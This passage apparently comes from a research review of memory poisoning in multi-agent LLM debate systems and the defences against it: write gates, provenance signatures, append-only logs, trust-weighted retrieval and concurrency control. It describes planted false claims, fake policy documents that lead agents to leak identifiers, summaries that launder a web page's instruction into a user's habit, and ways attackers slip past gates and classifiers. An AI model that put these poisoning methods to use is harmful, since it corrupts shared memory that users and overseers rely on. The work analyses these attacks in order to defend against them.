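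The comparison also depends on how collapse selected a claim. Because the ranking favoured later dates and every lie had a later date, collapse would normally select the lie whenever the search found both claims. In a separate test on 100 questions, about half of them poisoned, the top claim scored an F1 of 0 against the right answer when the ranking used dates, and 0.387 when dates were removed so that trust came first. The agents' final answers scored 0.32 either way, because the agents could see the whole list.

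A collapse setting that ranked claims by trust might therefore have done better than the one in the main test, although a score of 0.387 suggests that it would still often pick the lie. Khan and colleagues do not report testing one. Their result is strong evidence against keeping only the newest claim when attackers can choose dates, but weaker evidence against choosing a winner in other ways.

### The limit that hid most of the effect

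Showing agents the conflict seemed to help much less in the first runs. F1 rose by 0.043 over all 100 questions and by 0.084 on the 51 poisoned ones. Successful attacks fell from five to three, which could easily be chance.

The cause was a limit on how many links the search could consider, which Khan and colleagues had set at 40 before the experiments. The search sorted links by their distance from the starting point and then by trust, not by relevance to the question. A speaker in a long conversation may have hundreds of links, so the one with the answer was often left out. The planted contradiction was within reach on only 12 of the 51 poisoned questions. On every other question, the two settings produced identical prompts, so their results could not differ. Raising the limit to 100 put the contradiction within reach on 27 of the poisoned questions, and raising it to 200 did so on 40.

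The main result comes from later runs with a limit of 200, in which every question had a planted lie. Changing a setting after seeing a disappointing result can bias a study. Here the risk is smaller, because the researchers could count the reachable contradictions without looking at any answers, they published both sets of results, and they repeated the other tests of conflict handling with the new limit. Not all of those results were favourable:

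| Mechanism | Change in F1, limit of 40 | Change in F1, limit of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Surfacing conflicts, graph search | +0.043 | +0.340 |
| Surfacing conflicts, search method chosen per question | +0.077 | +0.143 |
| Gate on new entries | −0.019 | −0.075 |
| Provenance used to choose the search method | −0.002 | −0.096 |
| Trust weights in retrieval | −0.059 | −0.065 |
| Dates in the ranking of claims | +0.001 | −0.004 |

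The confidence intervals exclude zero for both surfacing rows under both limits, and for the gate and the provenance row under the higher limit.

On poisoned questions alone, the graph gain from surfacing grew about fourfold, from 0.084 in the first runs to 0.340 in the later ones. The paper describes an eightfold increase, but its starting figure of 0.043 is an average that includes unpoisoned questions, on which surfacing could do nothing. When the system chose a search method for each question, the gain on poisoned questions fell from 0.195 in the first runs to 0.143 in the later ones.

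### A weaker result on Wikipedia articles

Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 questions from HotpotQA. The memory for each question contained ten Wikipedia paragraphs, with each article's title used as the writer. These memories were small enough that the limit on links made no difference.

Showing agents conflicts raised F1 by 0.032 across all the questions, which could be chance. On the 33 questions where a conflict reached the prompt, F1 rose by 0.111 (confidence interval 0.010 to 0.232). Successful attacks fell from three to two out of 67.

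The smaller effect has several possible causes. The collapse setting already scored 0.388 on this test, so there was less to gain. HotpotQA also uses a wider variety of relations, which made it harder to find a believable false object, and some of the false objects were the wrong type of thing. The paragraphs had no dates, so the researchers gave each one an invented date a day after the previous one. The result supports surfacing in general but provides little evidence about real changes over time.

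### A gate that admitted the lies

DebateGraph also has a gate that scores each new link before storing it. The score is

ρ = c × (weighted average of g, b and κ) × (1 − γ)

Here c is the writer's credibility, and g, or groundedness, measures whether the memory already contains the two things the link connects. b equals 1 / (1 + d), where d is the number of existing links between those two things. κ measures how well the relation fits, and γ is a penalty for contradicting an existing link. The system admits the new link if ρ is at least the median score of previously admitted links.

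The gate rejected none of the 122 lies. Khan and colleagues then made three repairs. They scored the old links against the complete graph, as they did the new ones. They compared links that would displace an older claim only with other links of that kind. Finally, they made the penalty for a contradiction depend on the score of the older claim. Only the last repair made a difference, and the gate then rejected three lies.

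The main problem is groundedness. Suppose the memory knows about *E.T.*, *Poltergeist* and Tobe Hooper but has never mentioned the composer John Williams. *E.T.* and Hooper are three links apart, through the shared release year and *Poltergeist*. If the three parts of the score have equal weight, a false link and a true one might score as follows:

| Proposed link | g | b | κ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
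| (*E.T.*, directed by, Tobe Hooper) | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (*E.T.*, music by, John Williams) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The false link scores higher because it contains nothing new. The penalty for a contradiction barely helps. After the last repair, the system multiplies the false link's score by 1 minus the score of the link it contradicts. If the correct link scores 0.20, the false link still gets 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60.

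The experiment showed the same pattern. The memory already contained the object of every planted lie but only 53% of the correct objects. After the repairs, the lies scored 0.44 on average, above the threshold of 0.20. True statements that repeated an existing link scored 0.83, so a higher threshold could have separated them from the lies. But it would also have kept out true statements about people and places new to the memory, which are more useful to store than repetitions.

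With the higher limit on links, the gate lowered F1 by 0.075, and successful attacks rose from seven to nine. The logs suggest that this happened because the gate often downgraded a true claim when admitting a lie that contradicted the claim, and the agents could see the downgrade in the list. Across the 122 questions, the gate rejected three links but marked 123 existing ones as superseded.

### Why EquiMem did better

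EquiMem's gate outperformed every alternative in Meng and colleagues' main tests, although it resembles DebateGraph's. Both gates use a running median as the threshold and check how a new link fits the graph around it. The most obvious difference is that EquiMem's gate also uses evidence from the auditors' searches.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. Meng and colleagues also tested EquiMem with the G-Memory store, without an attacker. When they removed the auditors' evidence, scores fell but stayed 2.2 to 10.5 points above those of unprotected memory in all 12 combinations of framework and test. The graph checks alone therefore seem to have removed some ordinary mistakes.

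DebateGraph's gate could help only by stopping lies, not by removing ordinary mistakes, because the researchers treated links from the original conversations as true and let them bypass it. The two studies also tested different kinds of lies. The graph attack on EquiMem connects two things at least three links apart, which the path check is supposed to detect. For DebateGraph's false links, Khan and colleagues chose objects that already appeared with the same relation, whatever their distance. The models had eight billion parameters in EquiMem's main tests and about 120 billion in DebateGraph's.

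An experiment to decide between these explanations would keep the model, store, questions and debate procedure the same and compare three versions: no gate, a gate with graph checks only, and the same gate with the auditors' searches. Researchers would test each version on both kinds of lie, ordinary mistakes by the agents, and true corrections of false entries. Rejecting an entry and marking an older one as superseded should be switched on and off separately. The researchers would measure accuracy, attack success, and the share of true entries that the gate rejects.

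If the auditors' searches stopped the lies from the DebateGraph test without blocking true corrections, the missing evidence would explain the gate's failure. If they didn't, EquiMem's success would depend on facing easier attacks or removing ordinary mistakes. The second outcome seems more likely for graph memory, where EquiMem doesn't look for contradictions. A false director of *E.T.* connects to an auditor's path about the film as well as the true one does. Khan and colleagues conclude that a gate should compare a new claim directly with the claim it would replace. This comparison can reveal a conflict, but the system still needs evidence about which claim is right.

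### When the newer claim is right

Every conflict that Khan and colleagues planted was an attack, and the later claim was always false. In ordinary use, the later claim is often a genuine update, and showing agents the old one can cause mistakes.

*MindMemOS* (2026) therefore takes the opposite approach. Between sessions, its system settles conflicts and archives the older memory, in a process it calls dreaming. In one example, the answering model retrieved two conflicting memories and gave the outdated answer, *Rurouni Kenshin*. After the system archived the older memory, the model gave the expected answer, *The Fairly OddParents*. The model no longer has to compare dates, but the system would also archive a correct memory if an attacker wrote a newer one that conflicted with it.

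How the prompt presents an old claim also affects accuracy. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared two ways of recording changed facts. Listing each version as a separate dated link gave 72 correct answers out of 81, while describing the history in prose gave 79. Spencer attributes the lower score to the separate links putting outdated values in front of the model. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a system should state how two claims relate, not just list them.

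Dates can also mislead a model that sees both claims. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added artificial publication dates to search results and asked seven models to rank them. All seven moved passages with recent dates up the list. When two passages were equally relevant, adding dates reversed the models' preference by up to 25% on average. The larger models were less biased, though all seven are now old. An attacker who controls dates may therefore keep some of its advantage even when the system shows both claims.

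Other systems settle a conflict only if they have grounds to. In *MoM* (2026), a new message can supersede an old claim, mark it as wrong or contest it. If two messages name different rooms for a meeting and nothing shows which takes precedence, the system keeps both until a later message settles the question. *MoM* argues against overwriting because it makes a wrong update impossible to undo.

*Rashomon Memory* (2026) uses formal rules of argument to choose among several perspectives on the same events. The perspectives criticise one another. The system accepts any perspective that no other criticises, rejects those that an accepted one criticises, and repeats the process with the rest. If every perspective is criticised from the start, the system accepts none and reports the disagreement. The rules always give the same result for the same criticisms, but the quality of those criticisms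 is uncertain because a language model writes them.

Some conflicts have more than one right answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) assigns an agent to each retrieved document, has the agents debate, and uses another model to write the final answer. A question about Michael Jordan may refer to different people of that name, so the system can give several answers. It can also leave out claims that the debate exposes as misinformation. DebateGraph's F1 score uses only one reference answer, so it wouldn't reward giving several.

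### Giving agents the whole conversation

A simpler alternative is to put the whole conversation in every prompt. This was more accurate than any retrieval method that Khan and colleagues tried. The table gives F1 on two sets of 100 LoCoMo questions:

| | Full conversation | Vector search | Graph search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about several facts or about time | 0.503 | 0.304 | 0.154 |
| Questions about a single fact | 0.662 | 0.288 | 0.048 |
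| Tokens per question, approximately | 147,000 | 6,400 | 11,300 |

The full conversation used about 13 times as many tokens as graph search and 23 times as many as vector search. The paper reports 10% more F1 for the 13-fold increase in tokens, but that figure compares the full conversation's 0.503 in the table with surfacing's 0.456, and the two scores come from different questions. On the 100 questions of the first conflict test, the full conversation scored 0.609 and the best retrieval method scored 0.384, though that test used the lower limit on links.

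Better searching alone wouldn't close the gap. When the researchers raised the limit on links from 40 to 200, graph search found 76% of the necessary evidence, up from 30%, but F1 on the first set of questions rose only from 0.154 to 0.155. Agents seem to find a list of short links much harder to use than the original dialogue. This may also be why graph search did worse than vector search here, while the graph stores tested by Meng and colleagues, which also kept the original text, did better than the vector stores on LoCoMo.

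Chhikara and colleagues found a smaller gap with a single GPT-4o-mini model. A language-model judge accepted 72.9% of the model's answers when the model read the full conversation, which took about 26,000 tokens per question. The judge accepted 66.9% with the smaller version of their memory, which took about 1,800 tokens, and 68.4% with the larger version, which took about 3,600. The slowest 5% of answers took at least 17.1 seconds with the full conversation and at least 1.4 seconds with the smaller memory.

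The advantage of reading the full history may shrink as the history grows. Spencer found that with three weeks of simulated chats and emails, reading the full history matched or beat every memory system. With nine weeks, the best memory system used about half as many tokens for reading as the full history did, and whether it was more accurate depended on which model judged the answers.

The longest LoCoMo conversation has 23,864 tokens, so all of them fit easily into a modern model's context window. The case for retrieval in these tests is therefore that it costs less. A shared memory covering years of debates could be too large for any prompt, but Khan and colleagues didn't test one of that size. Even a full transcript would show agents both sides of a conflict only if the system hadn't already edited one out.

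### How far the result carries

Khan and colleagues used only gpt-oss-120b. They tried to repeat the work with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but one question was still running after 35 minutes. A weaker model might be worse at choosing between rival claims, and a stronger one might need less help.

The questions were also unusually suitable for the method, since only about a fifth of the LoCoMo questions had an answer that fitted into one single-valued link. The system can't recognise a conflict between two explanations, two plans or two readings of the same event, which agents often debate. The lies came from a template and directly contradicted a stored fact. But the false guidance in Ahn and Chang's attack could concern a question about which the memory holds nothing else, so there would be no rival claim to show.

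Showing agents a conflict also works only if the true claim is in the memory and the search finds it. If agents share a misconception and have stored only the false claim, they will see no conflict. An attacker could also repeat a false claim under several names to make it look better supported.

The agents may have recognised the planted claims partly by who wrote them. LoCoMo conversations are between two people, but the planted claims came from someone outside the debate, and the list of rival claims shown to the agents named each claim's writer. The prompt left out the label that marked a claim as planted, but a stranger's statement about a speaker's life might still look suspicious. No reported run left out the writers' names, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from seeing two claims and how much from seeing who made them.

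Spencer's results suggest that recording who made a statement can matter a great deal. Answers drawn from a graph that stored other people's statements as claims by those people never repeated a planted falsehood as fact, in 42 attempts on 14 questions. Answers from the raw transcript, which also shows who said what, resisted the falsehoods too. Answers from memories that stored the same statements as plain facts repeated some of them.

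## Recording who wrote what and limiting who may write

A reader can judge an entry by its writer only if the name on the entry is correct. Ordinary computer security methods can establish who wrote an entry, keep its history intact and limit who may write, but they don't guarantee that an entry is true.

### Authenticated writers and signed entries

Authenticating a writer means checking that it is who it claims to be. A simple system gives each agent a secret password and attaches the agent's name to everything that arrives with that password. This stops agent B from writing under agent A's name, but readers must trust the system to attach the names correctly.

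Digital signatures let readers check for themselves who wrote an entry. Each writer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key that everyone can see. The writer's software calculates a signature from the entry and the private key. Anyone can then use the public key to confirm that the signature belongs to that exact entry, and the check fails if even one letter has changed.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory in which each entry's signature covers its text, its writer, its date and the list of earlier entries it draws on. When an agent searches the memory, the system drops any entry that lacks a valid signature from a registered key.

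A signature proves only that someone used the writer's key. If an outsider changes an agent's instructions, the agent still signs its entries correctly. If the writer supplies the date, a false date also gets a valid signature, so a system that relies on dates should record them itself.

### Append-only history and rollback

In an append-only log, the system adds records but never changes or removes them. Readers can use hashes to detect tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same hash.

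MemLineage uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries in a log into a single value called the root. Suppose the log has four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄. The system hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, hashes h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄, and hashes h₁₂ and h₃₄ together to get the root. Changing entry 3 changes h₃, h₃₄ and the root, so anyone who kept the old root will notice. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the system supplies h₄ and h₁₂, and the reader recalculates the root. For a log of a million entries, such a proof needs only about 20 hashes.

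The protection depends on someone other than the log's operator keeping a copy of the root. An operator with the only copy could rewrite the history and calculate a new root. Checking the log also can't reveal an entry that the system never recorded.

MemLineage deletes an entry by adding a marker called a tombstone, which identifies the entry and records the reason. The original stays in the log, so nobody can secretly remove evidence.

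Rollback means restoring the memory to an earlier state. If the agents stored "Tobe Hooper directed *E.T.*" on Monday and 200 other entries by Friday, going back to Sunday removes the false entry along with the other 200. Rollback doesn't change answers users have already received. The system could instead replay the log without the false entry, but this would bring back any entries that agents based on the false one. To remove those as well, the system needs a record of which entries they are.

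### Permission to write and to read

A write permission determines who may add or change entries. In a debate, agents might be allowed to propose entries but not to edit each other's, while only the commit program can store entries. This prevents outsiders from writing to the memory, but it doesn't stop an authorised agent from planting false guidance in an ordinary debate.

Read permissions mainly protect secrets, but they also limit how many agents an error reaches, as separate memory banks do. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the memory into a private tier, where only the user who supplied a piece of information can see it, and a selectively shared tier. Permissions differ between users and change over time. Every piece carries a record of its origin that nobody can alter.

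### The Biba and Clark–Wilson models

Two classic models combine such rules into a policy for a whole system. Kenneth Biba's model, from the 1970s, assigns an integrity level to each program and each piece of data. A program may not read data below its own level or write data above it, so unreliable information can't reach a higher level.

Suppose a film database has a high integrity level, the agents and their shared memory a middle level, and web pages a low one. Biba's strict rule would forbid the agents to read web pages. A softer version lets a program read low-level data but then lowers the program to the same level. In a debate, if agent A reads a web page and drops to the low level, B and C drop too when they read A's answer in the next round. The rule is reasonable because the web page may have influenced all three, but none of them may now write to the shared memory unless the system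 has some way to raise an entry's level again.

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson published a model for controlling who may change business records and how. Users can change protected data only through approved procedures, and each user may run only certain procedures on certain data. Raw input becomes protected data once a procedure has checked it. Other procedures verify that the protected data is consistent, and a log records every change. Sensitive tasks require more than one person, so the employee who orders goods can't also approve the payment.

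In a debate, an agent's message would be the raw input, and the commit rule would be the approved procedure. The agent that contributed an entry couldn't audit it, and a regular check could look for films listed with two directors. But dividing a task among agents protects less when they are copies of one model and share its errors.

### How a summary loses its sources

Both models assume that the system has a record of where information came from, but summarising can erase that record. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a web page containing an instruction to resume a certain workflow when setting up monitoring. The agent summarises the page, and the memory lists the workflow as the user's own. A later agent follows it as an established habit, although the user never mentioned it.

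The same thing can happen with a fact. A web page names Hooper as the director of *E.T.*, and agent A writes in the shared memory, "The group's research found that Hooper directed *E.T.*" The signature is valid because A did write the sentence, but the entry doesn't show that the research consisted of one unreliable page.

Xu and colleagues had six small and medium-sized models write such summaries. The instructions asked the models to be helpful but did not ask them to track sources. In scenarios based on a standard set of agent tasks, at least 95.8% of the summaries of malicious material presented it as the user's history or as an approved procedure.

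Their remedy is a rule that a summary can't have more authority than its least authoritative source. The system stores the source label separately from the text, so writing "user-confirmed" in the text doesn't raise its authority. Before an agent makes a purchase or changes a password, the system checks that the user confirmed it. In their tests, the system blocked every unauthorised high-risk action, but this largely follows from the rule, because they assumed the labels were correct. The rule helps less in a debate, which produces an answer rather than an action. Their policy lets agents use outside material for low-risk purposes such as reading, so the false claim about Hooper could still reach the debaters.

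Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that the system has to attach the label when it writes the entry, because the text alone may not reveal its origin later. A program checked all 3,270 states that a simplified model of the system could reach. It found no security violation with Louck's full rule, but found one when the labelling was switched off. This doesn't establish that real software follows the rule. According to *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), Louck also shows that an origin can disappear when a trusted tool repeats untrusted text or when an attacker manufactures agreement from several sources.

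### Labels that follow an entry

If each entry lists the entries it draws on, the system can find everything that depends on a bad source. Suppose the memory contains these four entries, and someone discovers that the web page is wrong:

| Entry | Based on | Status after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Web page: Hooper directed *E.T.* (1982) | | Withdrawn |
| 2. The group found that Hooper directed *E.T.* | 1 | Flagged |
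| 3. Hooper directed *Poltergeist* (1982) | Film database | Unchanged |
| 4. Hooper had two films out in 1982 | 2 and 3 | Flagged |

The system flags entries 2 and 4 instead of deleting them, because an entry with a bad source can still be true. An agent can then check whether other evidence supports each entry.

Knowing what an entry is based on is harder, since an agent may read twenty entries and use only one. MemLineage can have a second model estimate, from 0 to 1, how much each entry in the prompt influenced the new one. The new entry gets the worst label among the entries whose influence exceeds a threshold.

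A warning label can disappear over a long chain of summaries. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the estimated influence falls by 30% at each step, from 0.90 to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the warning remains for four steps and disappears at the fifth. An entry with no influence above the threshold is labelled "trusted", the best label, by default. This default favours the attacker, although Ouyang and Hou call it conservative. They acknowledge that an attacker could exploit it by pushing the estimates down, and that a designer could make "untrusted" the default, though this would cause more false alarms.

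The alternative is to treat everything in the prompt as fully influential. No warning would fade, but debaters read all of each other's answers, so one web page could cause nearly every entry written after the first round to be flagged. Biba's softer rule has the same problem.

Ouyang and Hou compared signatures alone with their full system on three scripted attacks. Signatures alone stopped the attack in which the attacker had no registered key, but failed in the other two, where the poisoned entry carried the agent's own valid signature. The full system stopped all three. The test used a fixed list of scores in place of the model that estimates influence, so the results show only that the rules work when the estimates are good enough.

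### Permission first, trust second

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's permission to read an entry, which is yes or no, from how much the entry deserves to count, which is a matter of degree. If a single trust score combined the two, a highly relevant entry could rank well even though the agent had no right to see it.

MAP-Graph therefore removes all forbidden entries before it ranks the rest. An agent may read a summary only if it may read all of the summary's sources. For example, if agents A, B and C may read one source and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two.

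The system then multiplies each remaining entry's similarity to the query by its path trust, which is the product of these factors, capped at 1:

- **Source trust:** the lowest trust value among the entry's original sources, or 0.80 if it has no recorded source.
- **Path integrity:** 1 for a clean history, multiplied by 0.25 if the history includes an untrusted or poisoned source, by 0.45 for a private one and by 0.15 for a revoked one.
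- **Transformation:** 1 minus a loss for each rewriting, such as 0.10 for a summary and 0.03 for each further step from the source.
- **Verification:** 1 plus 0.05 for each highly trusted source, up to 1.20.
- **Writer reliability:** 0.95 by default.

There is also a permission factor, which is 1 for every entry that passes the filter. The next table applies these constants to three invented entries. The film database has a source trust of 0.9 and counts as highly trusted, while the web page has a source trust of 0.4 and is labeled untrusted.

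| Entry | Path trust | Similarity | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the film database: Spielberg | 0.9 × 1 × 0.87 × 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Summary of the web page: Hooper | 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.87 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Agent's message with no source: Hooper | 0.8 × 1 × 0.92 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The web page's claim drops far down the ranking, as intended. But the same claim scores 0.66 if an agent draws it from its own training and cites nothing. An agent promoting a false claim therefore does better by citing no source than by citing a bad one. This matters in debates, where agents often rely on what they learned in training.

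Finally, MAP-Graph checks the evidence again when an agent proposes to act. An answer needs at least one supporting entry with a path trust of 0.30, an ordinary action needs 0.60, and a high-risk action needs 0.85. The unsourced claim about Hooper would be enough to support an answer and even an ordinary action.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 synthetic office, software and research tasks, and none of the poisoning attacks succeeded. The system handled 95.0% of the tasks acceptably, compared with 74.7% for the best alternative, which checked each entry's own labels but not its history. It chose exactly the right response in 72.7% of cases. This is lower mostly because the 95.0% figure includes any safe response, such as blocking an action when the right choice was to remove some private details.

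The benchmark supplied labels for which sources were poisoned, private or revoked, so that last result shows that the system can act on correct labels and carry them through summaries. It is little evidence that the system can recognise poison. The memory also started fresh for each task, so the test doesn't cover a store that grows over many debates.

Switching off the permission filter raised acceptable outcomes slightly, to 96.0%, and exactly right responses to 78.6%, because the agents had more information. But every recorded attempt to read a forbidden entry then succeeded. Someone who looked only at the final outcomes would have concluded that the system worked better without the filter.

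### When the memory is at fault and the model gets the blame

Without a record of who wrote each entry, investigators may not think to check the shared memory. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this the misattribution gap. In their scenario, someone uploads a fake company policy that requires agents to include customer numbers in reports, which the real policy forbids. The shared memory stores the document without recording who supplied it. Three agents preparing a report retrieve it along with genuine policies and follow it. The company sees the forbidden data in its reports, concludes that the model is faulty and retrains it. The problem returns because the document is still in the memory.

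They tested 70 such documents in a memory with 90 genuine ones. With gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model, 65 of them made the agents reveal forbidden identifiers more often. For 59 of those 65, the model cited the document as its authority in its written reasoning. This is good evidence that a model can treat a stored document as having authority it never had.

The paper's claims about detection are too strong. According to the abstract, four safety classifiers detected nothing, but in the detailed results this is true of only two, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian. LlamaGuard flagged 20% of the final reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of the reports and 14% of the documents at upload. Ahad and colleagues attribute the failures to the documents' official tone. But when they tested five blunt versions of the same instructions, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian each caught only one,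 so tone may explain little of these two classifiers' failure.

The researchers tried three methods of finding the cause of the 64 documented failures. One attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to the memory and 32 to the model, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. The abstract also reports the first result. The reported p-value of 5.21 × 10⁻²² is 0.465⁶⁴, the probability that a method with 53.5% accuracy would be wrong 64 times in a row if the cases were independent. But the cases were similar documents in the same kind of pipeline, so one systematic flaw in the method could explain all 64 errors.

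Ahad and colleagues also say they have proved that an auditor can't distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model by examining the model. Their proof compares the log of a poisoned system with the log of a system that has a bad model and a harmless document in place of the planted one. They treat the logs as identical because the classifiers label both documents safe. But by the paper's own definition, the logs include the retrieved text, which an auditor could read. An auditor could also run the model with an empty memory, and only a misaligned model would still misbehave. The argument establishes the much weaker claim that someone who sees only what two systems have in common can't tell them apart.

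Their best diagnostic method contradicts the stronger reading because it removes entries one at a time and reruns the system until the harm stops. It found the responsible entry in 21 of 24 usable attack scenarios and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones.

Ahad and colleagues also tried labelling every uploaded document as external and deleting phrases that looked like instructions to include a data field. The label stayed with the document between sessions, and the method blocked 107 of 110 attacks. An existing system that kept its labels only until the session ended lost them in 101 of the same 110 cases. In another test, on health records, the new labels survived every time, but two of the models still revealed the identifiers in 15 of 16 cases. The researchers concede that the label disappears when an agent summarises the document.

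### Suspicious patterns and repeated checks

Records of who wrote what can reveal an attack even if each entry looks harmless. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, checks whether the retrieved entries share a writer, arrived in a burst or came from the same context. It flags clearly suspicious groups, lets clean ones through and sends borderline ones to a language-model judge.

Llama-3.1-70B caught 31% of the poisoned entries when judging entries one by one, and Mistral-7B caught none. The check on writers and timing caught at least 93% with either model. Across 48 combinations of model, search method and data, adding this check raised the median detection rate from 30% to 100% and cut calls to the judge by 67.8%. The judge's average false-alarm rate is mathematically guaranteed to be at most about 8.2% if new clean groups resemble those used to set its threshold.

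Debate might be a difficult case for this method because honest debaters also write many entries within minutes, in the same context and under a few names. Designers would need to set the thresholds using honest debates, and a patient attacker could still spread its entries over several weeks.

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks an entry when an agent writes it, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses it. In a test of choosing actions under attack, the team completed 88.4% of tasks correctly with full checking, compared with 65.0% with checks at retrieval only. The share of honest agents' answers that drew on poisoned entries and failed fell from 21.6% to 0.1%. In a separate test, removing the check on the move to shared memory did the most damage, probably because that step exposes an entry to the whole team.

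But the guard uses the benchmark's answer key to adjust its trust in each entry according to whether the team's answers were right. Without the key, correct completion fell to 67.7% and the share of damaged answers rose to 16.3%. Most of the guard's advantage over checking at retrieval therefore depended on knowing the correct answers, which aren't available in a debate about an open question. Xiong and colleagues also assume that the records of origin are reliable.

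### When two agents write at once

Honest agents with valid permissions can still damage a memory if their timing is unlucky. Suppose one entry lists Spielberg's films, and two agents want to add to it:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Stored list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the list | Reads the list | *Jaws* |
| 2 | Saves the list with *E.T.* added | | *Jaws*, *E.T.* |
| 3 | | Saves the list with *Lincoln* added | *Jaws*, *Lincoln* |

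B never saw A's addition, so B's version erases it, which is called a lost update. Version numbers can prevent this. Both agents read version 1, and A's change creates version 2. When B tries to save a change to version 1, the store rejects it, and B has to read the list again. The store could also keep each film as a separate entry, so that neither agent has to replace the other's text.

A stale read is a different problem. For example, B reads that Hooper directed *E.T.*, A corrects the entry, and B then answers "Hooper" from the old version. The debate's outcome could then depend on which agent ran faster.

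A snapshot makes the timing predictable. The system saves a copy of the memory at the start of each round, all agents read that copy, and their changes take effect at the end of the round. Auditors therefore judge every proposal against the same memory, but a correction made during a round doesn't reach the agents until the next one.

Snapshots don't prevent all conflicts. Suppose the memory lists no director for *E.T.*, and a rule allows only one per film. Agent A checks the snapshot, finds no director and proposes Spielberg. Agent B does the same and proposes Hooper. Either proposal alone would obey the rule, but merging both would give the film two directors. The system therefore has to check the proposals against each other before merging them.

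### Writing without coordination

Agents don't always have to wait for one another. According to the CALM theorem, which Meiklejohn summarises from work by Joseph Hellerstein and Peter Alvaro, separate computers can do a task consistently without coordination if and only if the task is monotonic. In a monotonic task, new information never forces the system to take back an earlier conclusion.

Adding signed claims to a set is monotonic, so two copies of the memory end up with the same two claims even if one receives A's first and the other receives B's first. Meiklejohn uses this to explain why the shared trip-planning notebook worked without locks, because agents only added to it.

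Some questions about the set are also monotonic. The answer to "Have at least three auditors approved this entry?" can change from no to yes but never back, as long as auditors can't withdraw their votes. But a yes to "Has nobody objected?" isn't final, because an objection may still be on its way. Late messages also affect finding the newest claim and deleting an entry. A tombstone is an addition, but until it arrives, an agent may keep using the entry it cancels. These tasks need a point at which everyone agrees that all messages have arrived, such as the end of a round.

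The theorem guarantees that the copies of the memory will eventually match, but not that the agents will agree, because a language model may change its answer after reading one more entry. Meiklejohn knew of no published work that applied the theorem to language-model agents, so these applications are inferred from the theorem and have not been tested in experiments.

### Correct records of a mistake

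An authorised, correctly signed writer can still be wrong. The system will then have an excellent record of a false statement.

Requiring several members to endorse each entry helps protect a shared memory against a few malicious members. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a memory that counts only endorsements from verified, distinct identities and requires more of them than the expected number of malicious members. That many malicious members can't approve an entry by themselves, but the paper acknowledges that honest members can still endorse a poisoned entry by mistake.
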